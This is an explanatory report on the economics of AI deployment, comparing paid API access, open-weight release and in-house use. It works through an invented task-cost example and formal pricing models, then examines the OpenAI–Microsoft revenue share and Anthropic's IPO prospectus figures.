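# Paid API access or open release: who captures the economic value of AI automation

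## Three ways to deploy a model, and how the value of automated work is divided

An artificial intelligence (AI) developer has three main ways to deploy a model. The developer can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. It can keep the weights on its own servers and charge others to use the model over the internet. Or it can use the model only for its own research and businesses, without selling access.

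The choice affects who gains when AI takes over paid work. An employer that automates a task stops paying wages for it. The employer keeps some of that money or passes it on to customers as lower prices, and some goes to the software company that sold the tool, the developer of the underlying model, and the firms that supply chips and data centres. Control of the weights affects these shares, but so do factors no single developer decides, such as the quality of rival models.

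### What a buyer can do under each arrangement

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. With API access, a customer's software sends a request to the provider's servers, which run the model and return the answer. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", to distinguish it from training. The provider usually charges by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private, whether or not the developer sells access to it.

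An API customer gets a service under a contract that has limits. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its Claude models, a customer owns the output and may build the model into products for its own customers. It may not resell access without approval, reverse engineer the service, or use it to build a competing product or train a competing model. New list prices take effect within 30 days after Anthropic posts them. Anthropic can end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. It can also suspend service sooner, for example if supplying the customer would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for resulting losses.

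OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement set similar limits. Customers could put the model inside their own applications but could not resell access to their accounts or use the output to develop competing models. Price changes took effect 14 days after posting, and OpenAI could suspend a customer over a breach, a legal requirement or a security emergency. Both companies allow individually agreed prices, so a large buyer may well get better protection than the standard terms offer.

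Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. As Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) explain in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, the customer uploads its data, the provider does the training, and the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's machines. The provider then charges one fee for the training and another each time the customer uses the model.

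An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. The buyer can run it on its own or rented computers, alter it without asking, and sell services based on it, unless the licence forbids that. Licences differ, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to the restrictive conditions on Meta's Llama models. The developer can stop issuing new versions but cannot take the weights back, so a customer with a copy keeps a working model. The safeguards built into that copy are easier to remove than those of a closed model.

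Running an open model on one's own hardware can be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest open models, required at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before the servers around them. In return, the owner depended on no outside party and had a version that never changes. Many buyers prefer to pay a hosting provider, a company that runs open models on its servers and sells access to them. This is much like API access to a closed model, with a per-token price and a contract, but if the host raises its price or drops the customer, other companies can offer the identical model.

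When a developer uses a model only in-house, outsiders can buy what the developer makes with it, such as finished work or a drug candidate, but they can't use the model and have no say over it. Since buyers never have access to the model, the developer has no access to revoke, though it can stop selling the product.

Some deployments fall between these arrangements. The *International AI Safety Report* lists seven levels of access, from models kept for the developer's own use to unrestricted releases that include the training data and code. Some applications, such as the image generator Midjourney, let customers type in prompts but not connect their own software. A developer can also deploy different models in different ways. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models but kept its flagship models closed.

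### Who shares the gain

Seven kinds of party have a stake in an automated task:

- chip and cloud suppliers, which provide the computing power, or "compute";
- the developer, which trained the model;
- the hosting provider, if the model is open and the user does not run it alone;
- the application builder, which sells software built on a model it may not own;
- the employer, which used to pay someone to do the task;
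- the employer's customers;
- the workers who did it.

One company can fill several of these roles. Alibaba, for example, releases its Qwen models openly and also charges for running them on its own cloud.

The price that any of these parties charges is a poor measure of the value created. If an employer would have paid up to $100 for a task and gets it done for $30, it gains $70 that appears in nobody's sales figures. Economists call this difference consumer surplus. If the price then drops to $10, the software industry's revenue falls by two thirds, although the work done is the same. Value capture is the part of the gain that a given party keeps after paying its suppliers.

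In an invented example, a task costs an employer $100 in wages. A software company, the application builder, does it with AI for $30. The builder pays the model's developer $10 for API access, and the developer pays $2 for compute. The employer saves $70, the builder keeps $20, the developer keeps $8 and the compute supplier receives $2.

Now suppose an equally good open model exists. The builder can save $7 by paying a hosting provider $3 instead of paying the developer $10. Competition among builders, not the open model itself, determines who gets that $7. A builder with no serious competitors can still charge $30 and keep the savings. If several builders offer similar tools, they will undercut each other until the employer pays $23. The developer of the open model receives nothing from the transaction in either case, unless it is also the host.

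In the third arrangement, the developer does the task itself instead of selling access to the model. It sells the finished work for $95, just under what the employer would pay a person. No builder is involved, so the employer gains $5 and the developer keeps $93 after paying for compute.

| Who receives the $100 | API access | Open model, builder keeps the saving | Open model, builder passes it on | In-house use |
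|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | $70 | $70 | $77 | $5 |
| Application builder | $20 | $27 | $20 | $0 |
| Developer | $8 | $0 | $0 | $93 |
| Hosting provider | $0 | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Compute supplier | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |

These figures leave out many costs. The builder also has to pay for things such as programmers, sales staff and the people who deal with the model's mistakes. A developer that sells finished work has to take on most of these costs, so $93 overstates its gain from in-house use. The developer's $8 has to help pay for training and research, and the compute supplier has to buy electricity and chips out of its $2 of revenue.

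The table also has no row for the workers, who lose the $100. The economy's total gain depends on what they do next. If a worker finds other work at $100, society gets the old task done for $2 of compute and also gets the new work. If the best alternative pays $60, the worker is $40 worse off, and $40 of what the other parties share is a transfer from the worker rather than new value. The developer's deployment choice does not directly change the size of that loss. It affects workers mainly through price, because an employer will automate some tasks at $23 that it would leave to people at $30, and will leave many more to people at $95.

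The $95 needs a special condition, too. A developer can charge that much only if nobody else sells a comparable model. Where an open model of the same quality is available, some application builder will offer the task for $30 or $23, and the employer will take it. So a developer that keeps its model in-house still depends on what other developers do, and a single rival's decision to publish can undo its pricing. (Why a developer with a real lead might stop selling access is a separate argument.)

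Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, study why a company would publish weights and forgo the $8, using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and infer that owners expect later benefits to make up the rest, chiefly because they learn from what outside developers do with a model and use it to improve the next one. They calculate how large these later benefits must be to justify the owners' choice, assuming that owners choose the degree of openness that suits them best, but they do not observe any owner receiving them.

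### What moves the split

The buyer's next best option limits how much a developer can charge. In the example, an open model of equal quality pulls the $10 fee down towards $3. If the open model is somewhat worse, so that the builder has to spend $4 a task on extra checking, the closed model's developer can still charge nearly $7. A developer's margin therefore depends far more on its lead over the best substitute than on how useful its model is. The *International AI Safety Report* put the lead of closed models over open ones at less than a year at the start of 2026.

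Buyers do not always take the cheaper option. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech found that closed models cost about eight times as much per token as open ones in mid-2025 and still handled most of the traffic they measured. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, quotes Nagle on one reason: "People build a whole ecosystem around an existing closed model." Instructions, tests and software connections written for one model may work badly with another. If redoing them costs an application builder $50,000, a saving of $7 a task covers that cost after about 7,100 tasks. Large builders will switch, but small ones may never do so. The developer of the existing model can keep its price above a rival's by roughly the cost of switching.

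Economists disagree about how profit will be divided between the developer and the owners of computing power. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that the lasting profit goes to the owner of the model, because anyone can rent similar chips, so competition lowers the return on hardware, while the developer charges a markup over the cost of inference. The paper states that this is an assumption about a future state of the industry rather than an estimate from today's figures. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) forecasts instead that where a buyer can measure the quality of the work, prices fall towards the cost of compute, and profit moves to the owners of the physical resources that run the models and to whoever verifies and insures the results.

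The disagreement is about which input is scarce. Publishing a model's weights removes the scarcity of the model but not any scarcity of chips. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) adds that the owners of a fixed stock of chips earn a lasting profit only while demand strains the chips' capacity. In the example, suppose that demand for inference exceeds capacity and the cost of compute for a task rises from $2 to $9. The host of the open model now has to charge about $10, the $7 saving disappears, and the money that would have gone to a closed model's developer goes to the owner of the data centre.

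The division also depends on competition in the employer's own market. An employer that automates before its competitors can leave its prices unchanged and keep the $70. Once the competitors adopt the same tool, one of them will use the saving to undercut the others, and much of the $70 will go to customers through lower prices. Wide access, whether through an API or an open model, speeds this up. A developer could slow it down by giving a single employer exclusive access, and could charge for that exclusivity.

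Qian and colleagues model a developer that sells fine-tuning and inference to two rival application builders. As compute gets cheaper, the developer's profit and consumers' gains both rise, but the builders' profits may fall. In the model, policies that make the builders compete harder on quality always help consumers and move profit from the builders to the developer. More price competition can instead raise the builders' profits and lower the developer's.

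The total value to be divided is not fixed either. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms that decide separately automate more than they would if they decided together, which leaves both workers and the firms' owners worse off. No payment from one group to the other makes that outcome efficient. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that adding up savings like the one employer's $100 in the example across a whole economy can overstate how much there is to divide.

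### Two formal models

In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) study how a developer should price access when customers differ in how much they value the model's help across many kinds of task. The developer cannot see these values, but it can offer a menu of plans and let customers choose among them, which economists call screening.

Screening explains why a seller with market power still leaves some value to its buyers. Suppose a small token budget is worth $40 to a light user and $60 to a heavy one, and a large budget is worth $100 to the heavy user. If the seller prices the small plan at $40, the heavy user can buy it and gain $20. To sell the heavy user the large plan instead, the seller must leave them at least as well off, so it can charge no more than $80. The heavy user keeps $20 because the seller cannot tell the two apart. A developer that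 sells finished work can quote a price for each job and has less of this problem, which is one reason $95 is conceivable in-house but unlikely through an API.

Real customers have far more than two levels of value, and a different one for every task. Bergemann and colleagues show that, if the technology that turns tokens into results is the same across tasks, a single number can summarise each customer, which makes the problem solvable. The seller's best scheme is then a committed-spend contract. The customer pays for a budget and divides it as it likes among types of token (such as input and output), each priced at what it costs to produce. The seller makes its profit on the budget as a whole, so the customer has no reason to skimp on one type of token because of its markup. An earlier version, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (July 2025), studied a monopolist that offers plans with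 a fixed fee and a usage charge, and found that heavier users should face higher markups.

The newer paper also models a proprietary leader facing an "open-source fringe" of competing open-model suppliers. Bergemann and colleagues find that this competition changes both how much compute each customer gets and which customers get any. The general logic of screening suggests this happens because an open model available near cost gives every customer a fallback, so the leader has to offer each of them at least as good a deal.

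*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) starts from the developer's other decision, how open to be. It treats openness as a matter of degree, from good documentation for an API up to downloadable weights. Its economic model has two periods. In the first, a developer sets a fee per unit of use, w, which is either high or low, and a level of openness, η. An application builder then decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the foundation model. The builder earns θ per unit of use and pays the fee, and its effort costs cQ²/(1 + η), so openness makes adaptation cheaper. The builder's best choice is Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c. A lower fee and a more open model therefore both lead to a better application and more use.

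In the second period, a rival developer offers its own model at the low fee. The builder's experience with the first model makes staying cheaper by a factor of 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the builder learns from use. Openness increases use in the first period, but whatever the first developer published also makes the rival's model easier to adopt, by a factor of 1 + η. At equal fees, the builder stays only if kQ is at least η.

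The developer's best strategy depends on k. When learning is weak, it chooses what Xu and colleagues call Harvest, making the model fully open, charging a high fee, and not trying to keep the builder afterwards. When learning is stronger, it chooses Defend, charging the same high fee but limiting openness just enough to keep the builder. When learning is stronger still, it chooses Dominate, cutting the fee so that the builder uses the model heavily, learns a lot about it, and stays even though the model is fairly open.

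Under the formulas and illustrative numbers that Xu and colleagues use (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and openness of at most 1.5), the developer switches from Harvest to Defend at k ≈ 0.19 and cuts openness from 1.5 to about 0.3. The developer earns 7.8 over the two periods either way, but the application builder's profit falls from about 35.5 to 18.7, and the rival loses all its sales. At k ≈ 0.24 the developer moves to Dominate, and the builder's profit rises to about 38, slightly more than it made under full openness. The builder can therefore earn more with a partly open model and a low service fee than with a fully open model and a high one.

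This also causes what the paper calls the openness trap. If a government requires full openness, a developer that was playing Dominate can no longer keep the builder, so it stops trying to attract it and raises the fee. Everyone can end up worse off in total. But with the same illustrative numbers, the trap appears only for k between about 0.257 and 0.267, a narrow band at the top of the range the model covers, and it can disappear if the builder's experience carries over to other models. The trap is therefore a possibility to check for, but hardly a general argument against open release.

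Two assumptions limit what we can conclude about open weights from the economic model. The first is that competing AI models are about equally capable, which excludes a developer with a large lead. The second is that a developer controls the price of running its own AI model, however open it is, as Alibaba does when it sells Qwen on its own cloud. But in the $100 example, other companies can host the same weights for $3, so a developer that charged a high fee would have no customers.

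Xu and colleagues also model a merger between the developer and the application builder, which is the paper's closest case to in-house use. The merged firm charges itself no fee, puts more effort into adaptation, and uses only its own model. Its joint profit and consumers' gains both rise when learning is strong, but both can fall when learning is weak, because the firm cannot use a rival model that would have been cheaper to adapt.

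## OpenAI and Microsoft: the first paid API and the cloud partner's share

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, seven months after releasing the full weights of its previous language model for free. It had started in 2015 as a research lab that wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Fortune, 2020). In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm because, as its chief executive Sam Altman explained, big AI projects came with enormous computing bills. Around the same time, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its technology. Their contract, which they have since revised more than once, sets the percentage each company receives of the money from OpenAI's models.

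### Why OpenAI stopped publishing its best weights

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It published a small version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full weights in November. By then, two recent master's graduates had already recreated the software, according to a Wired report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020). OpenAI said that awareness of the risks had grown and that it had seen no evidence of misuse.

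GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2, and OpenAI kept its weights private. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) that the API's first users, who included Reddit and the study app Quizlet, got a free two-month trial.

In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, whereas small ones could also use an API. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused the API, but it could not take back published weights.

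The argument from the model's size is the weakest of these. Small firms did need somebody to run the model for them, but if the weights had been public, any cloud company could have done that. OpenAI later quoted its 2020 remarks about funding and misuse in a comment to the US government on open models, but left out the one about size.

The misuse argument was stronger. OpenAI admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application before it could go live, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. No developer can do this with weights that anyone can download. But the control that lets a developer refuse spammers also lets it charge other users. Safety and revenue both favoured the API, so the decision is poor evidence of which mattered more to OpenAI.

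Critics noticed the change of direction. Wired summed up the new pitch as "Pay us to put it to work in your business", a year after OpenAI had described a weaker model as too dangerous to release. The TechTalks essay *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product* revisited what OpenAI had written in 2019, when Microsoft invested. OpenAI had said then that the obvious way to cover costs was to "build a product, but that would mean changing our focus", so it would license technology to Microsoft instead. It ended up doing both. In September 2020, three months after the API launch, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and kept selling access itself.

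In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models that August.

### What Microsoft gets under the contract

Microsoft has committed $13.0 billion to OpenAI and had paid $11.9 billion of that by June 2026. In return, it holds about a quarter of the company, a licence to use the models, and a right to a share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI also buys much of its computing from Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

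The two companies have not included the percentage in their announcements. Quartz (2026) reports that it is 20%, citing a source who spoke to CNBC. OpenAI set out one revision of the terms in October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) announced another in April 2026.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays Microsoft | 20% of revenue until experts verify AGI | 20% of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap |
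| Microsoft pays OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI's models | Nothing |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Cloud computing | OpenAI agrees to buy a further $250 billion from Azure | Azure stays the main cloud, but OpenAI can sell through any other |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence. Under the 2025 terms, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's revenue share just when OpenAI's technology became most valuable. The 2026 terms remove that risk but cap the total Microsoft can receive. They may also end the payments sooner, since *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*, from the market-research firm Sacra, describes the earlier version as running through 2032.

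Neither company gave the size of the cap in April. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts it at $38 billion, but that is weak evidence. If that figure is right, and if the count began in April 2026, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. That would take just under four years at its September 2026 pace of about $50 billion a year, and less if sales keep growing. After that, Microsoft gets no share of further revenue. The arrangement therefore looks more like a loan that OpenAI repays out of sales than a permanent claim on the value of automated work.

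While it lasts, the share earns Microsoft money even when OpenAI sells through a competing cloud provider. When OpenAI made a deal with Amazon, between the two revisions, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the share had always covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

The October 2025 terms also allowed OpenAI to release open models that met certain capability criteria. The older contract cannot have blocked every open release, because OpenAI had published gpt-oss two months earlier. But Microsoft evidently had some say over which weights OpenAI could release, unsurprisingly, since it had an exclusive licence and a revenue share to protect.

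### How a dollar divides when a cloud company makes the sale

Customers can buy OpenAI's models from OpenAI or from a reseller such as Azure, and their choice greatly affects how their money is divided. Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, estimates that OpenAI counts about 20 cents of each dollar spent through a cloud partner as its own revenue (Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Combining this estimate with the contract terms gives the following split.

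| Where the customer spends $1 | OpenAI receives | Microsoft receives | Who pays to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly with OpenAI | 80 cents | 20 cents | OpenAI |
| On Azure, terms before April 2026 | About 20 cents | About 80 cents | Microsoft |
| On Azure, terms since April 2026 | Nothing | $1 | Microsoft |

The last row is based on Microsoft's announcement that it would stop paying OpenAI a share. Patience still used the 20-cent estimate in June, so either it describes the old terms or some payments continued.

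OpenAI has to pay for inference out of its 80 cents from each dollar of direct sales. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%. That leaves 33 cents for research, training and everything else if the margin already counts Microsoft's 20 cents as a cost, or 13 cents if it doesn't.

When a cloud company resells a developer's product, the developer can record the sale in two ways. Gross accounting treats the developer as the seller, so the developer books the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Net accounting treats the cloud company as the seller, so the developer books only what it receives. If the cloud company keeps $80 of a $100 sale, the developer is left with $20 under either method, but it reports $100 of revenue and $80 of expense under the gross method and $20 of revenue under the net method. US accounting rules permit both methods, depending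 on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI uses the net method for some partner sales.

This difference explains a $20 billion discrepancy in the press. In late September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected the figure to $50 billion. The higher figure counted partner sales in full and came from information given to investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, noted that Bloomberg had reported at about the same time that OpenAI expected to grow to $70 billion by the end of the year.

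If both figures are right, customers were spending about $70 billion a year on OpenAI's models, and cloud partners were keeping $20 billion of it. Microsoft's 20% of the remaining $50 billion would be another $10 billion. That would leave OpenAI with about $40 billion, or 57% of what customers paid, before its own computing costs. Anthropic seems to give up less to resellers. A source told Axios that switching to the net method would lower Anthropic's revenue by only 6–10% (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

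### OpenAI's third quarter of 2026

Annualised revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so it exceeds actual revenue when a company is growing. An annualised rate of $50 billion means sales of about $4.2 billion a month. OpenAI's actual revenue from July to September 2026 was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the previous quarter. New models, lower prices and AI agents brought in the extra business, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported.

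The operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 the quarter before. These figures exclude share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, which summarized Wall Street Journal reporting in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

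It is unclear how much of the revenue came from the API. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, but the reported figures do not separate API use from the ChatGPT subscriptions that companies buy for their staff. 金融界, citing The Information, reports that demand for new text and image models raised API sales. Advertising revenue was still small in August, at about $1 billion a year.

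Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the same three months, about 11% of its total, according to its quarterly filing (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). That was about as much as OpenAI received from its own customers. Microsoft's figure combines its share of OpenAI's revenue with OpenAI's cloud purchases. A 20% share of OpenAI's roughly $10 billion in revenue is about $2 billion, which leaves roughly $8 billion for computing. This split is approximate, partly because the October 2025 terms spread the share payments over a longer period. OpenAI had to pay its staff and other suppliers with money from elsewhere, mostly from investors.

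### What Microsoft would have earned if the weights had been public

If OpenAI had published GPT-3 and kept its later models closed, Microsoft would probably have lost little. Customers in 2026 are paying for much newer models, and the GPT-2 episode suggests that others would have caught up with GPT-3 anyway.

Publishing every flagship model would have cost Microsoft far more. Its licence already lets it run OpenAI's models, and since April 2026 it has owed OpenAI nothing for reselling them. Public weights would have added almost nothing to those rights, but they would have let every other cloud company run and resell the models without paying OpenAI, and Azure would have had to compete with all of them on price.

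The revenue share would also have shrunk, though not to zero. OpenAI could still have sold ChatGPT subscriptions and advertising, because most people want a finished product, not a file of weights. Naveen Rao, then a vice president at the data company Databricks, told Fortune in 2025 that value was moving from the models to the applications and systems built around them. That would soften the loss for OpenAI and for Microsoft, which also sells plenty of its own software. But Microsoft has so far earned its AI revenue mainly by supplying OpenAI, which accounts for about 70% of it, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

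Customers would still have needed computing to run an open model, but Azure would have had to win them one by one. Suppose that public weights had halved both OpenAI's revenue and its Azure purchases in the third quarter of 2026, and that Azure had won a quarter of the $4 billion of computing that moved elsewhere. Microsoft would have received $6 billion instead of $10 billion, made up of $1 billion from the revenue share, $4 billion from OpenAI's computing and $1 billion from other customers. It would have broken even only if cheaper access had raised those other customers' spending fivefold, to $5 billion. These proportions are guesses, and a fivefold increase is possible when prices fall steeply, but Microsoft would have given up contracted revenue for uncertain sales.

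Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was probably worth more than all of these payments, and it was also the most exposed to open release. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that the company had "roughly 10Xed" its investment (Microsoft). In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make a 25% stake worth about $310 billion on paper. Investors pay that much for a company losing $10.9 billion a quarter because they expect it to eventually charge well above cost. They would have much less reason to expect that if anyone could download its best model.

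## Anthropic: what its IPO prospectus shows about selling model access

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. The company sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights private. In 2026 it applied to hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, which required it to publish its accounts. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the most detailed public record so far of what a business built on API access earns and whom it pays. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended the accounts to the end of September.

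### Revenue and customers

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. About $13.1 billion of it came from business customers who pay according to how much they use the models, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Most of the rest came from subscriptions. (Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces, as You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, point out.)

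Usage fees depend on the model and the type of token. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much, and Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that output tokens cost more because a model can process a whole prompt in one pass but has to generate its answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the model for each token.

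At those prices, a job in which Opus 5.5 reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $6. A coding agent may read the same files many times while it edits and tests a program, so a customer's bill can grow quickly without any new users.

Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, when it had grown 144%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a run of Claude models that users disliked and a strong competing model from OpenAI, and mentions claims that summer is a weak season. If the models were the main cause, Anthropic's sales respond within months to how its models compare with rivals'.

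At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from 950 a year before. Of these, more than 1,900 had spent over $1 million and about 250 over $10 million. The 11,900 customers accounted for 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months of the year, but 21% in the third quarter.

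Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, so customers who paid $1 in the summer of 2025 were paying about $9 in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion. If all its customers then had increased their spending ninefold, they would have supplied $12.4 billion a year later, or nearly three quarters of total revenue. The true share is uncertain because the measure covers only customers who meet Anthropic's criteria, but most of the growth probably came from existing customers who used Claude more.

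### Where a dollar of revenue goes

Serving paid tokens cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If Opus 5.5 is typical, the $6 job above would cost Anthropic roughly 90 cents to run.

The 85% margin is new. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, which implies that it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, so serving customers took 88 cents of each dollar. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, by 许 for a Chinese financial site, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis attributes the change to newer chips, better software and more capable models. By the firm's figures, each megawatt of computing that Anthropic uses for inference brought in about $16 million a year in 2025 and more than $60 million in 2026. In May, the firm had estimated that the margin had risen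 from 38% to more than 70%, according to R&D World.

However, most of Anthropic's spending on computing went to research, including training new models, rather than to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The company spent $8.945 billion in total on computing and infrastructure in the half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting these amounts from revenue and from the operating loss of $693 million gives the following split.

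| First half of 2026 | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paid tokens | $2.4 billion | 15 cents |
| Other computing, mostly for research | $6.5 billion | 40 cents |
| All other operating costs | $8.0 billion | 49 cents |
| Operating loss | –$0.7 billion | –4 cents |

Kahn gives a higher figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, which cannot be right because it exceeds the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on all computing. It also does not fit the $5.6 billion that Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives for all computing in the second quarter, since Anthropic spent less in the first. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research and development budget, in which case about $3 billion of it would have gone to salaries and other non-computing costs.

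About 14 of the 49 cents in other costs were share-based pay and charitable contributions. Anthropic leaves these out of its adjusted profit, which was 10% of revenue for the half-year. If the Axios source who described Anthropic's reseller sales was right, another 6 to 10 cents went to cloud companies as their cut. That would leave 25 to 30 cents for cash salaries, marketing and everything else.

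The quarterly figures fluctuate a lot. Those for January to March in this table come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
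| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on two expenses, according to the amendment quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first was a non-cash expense of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations. The second was $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than capacity Anthropic had reserved for years ahead. It usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, but demand had exceeded its plans.

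The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term computing, about half of the quarter's bill, and only part of it is the premium for short notice. For example, if long-term contracts had cut that price by 25%, Anthropic would have saved $1.25 billion and made an operating profit of about $0.7 billion.

The net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly on notes that investors can convert into shares. When the estimated value of the shares rises, so does the value of Anthropic's debt to the noteholders, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

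### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has so far rented nearly all of its computing. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Reports of its total commitments vary from about $475 billion to $895 billion, largely because they count different contracts.

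| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing, of which Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft account for $390 billion | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | The cloud purchases plus deals to lease chips | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones, leases that have not started and deals made after September | Rijo |

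Another total that circulated after the first filing was $637 billion, which Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, quotes from the investor Tomasz Tunguz. It probably covers much the same contracts as Tully's $630 billion. The $895.4 billion is the most complete figure, and almost all of it is for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed it only in the amendment, so commentators who judged the commitments in October used smaller figures.

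Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the year to September 2027. Another $378 billion falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. At the end of September it had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, a fifth of what it owes suppliers over the next twelve months. Many customers pay only for what they use, and Kahn reports that their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic must pay much of what it owes whether or not it uses the capacity, and by Tully's count it cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion.

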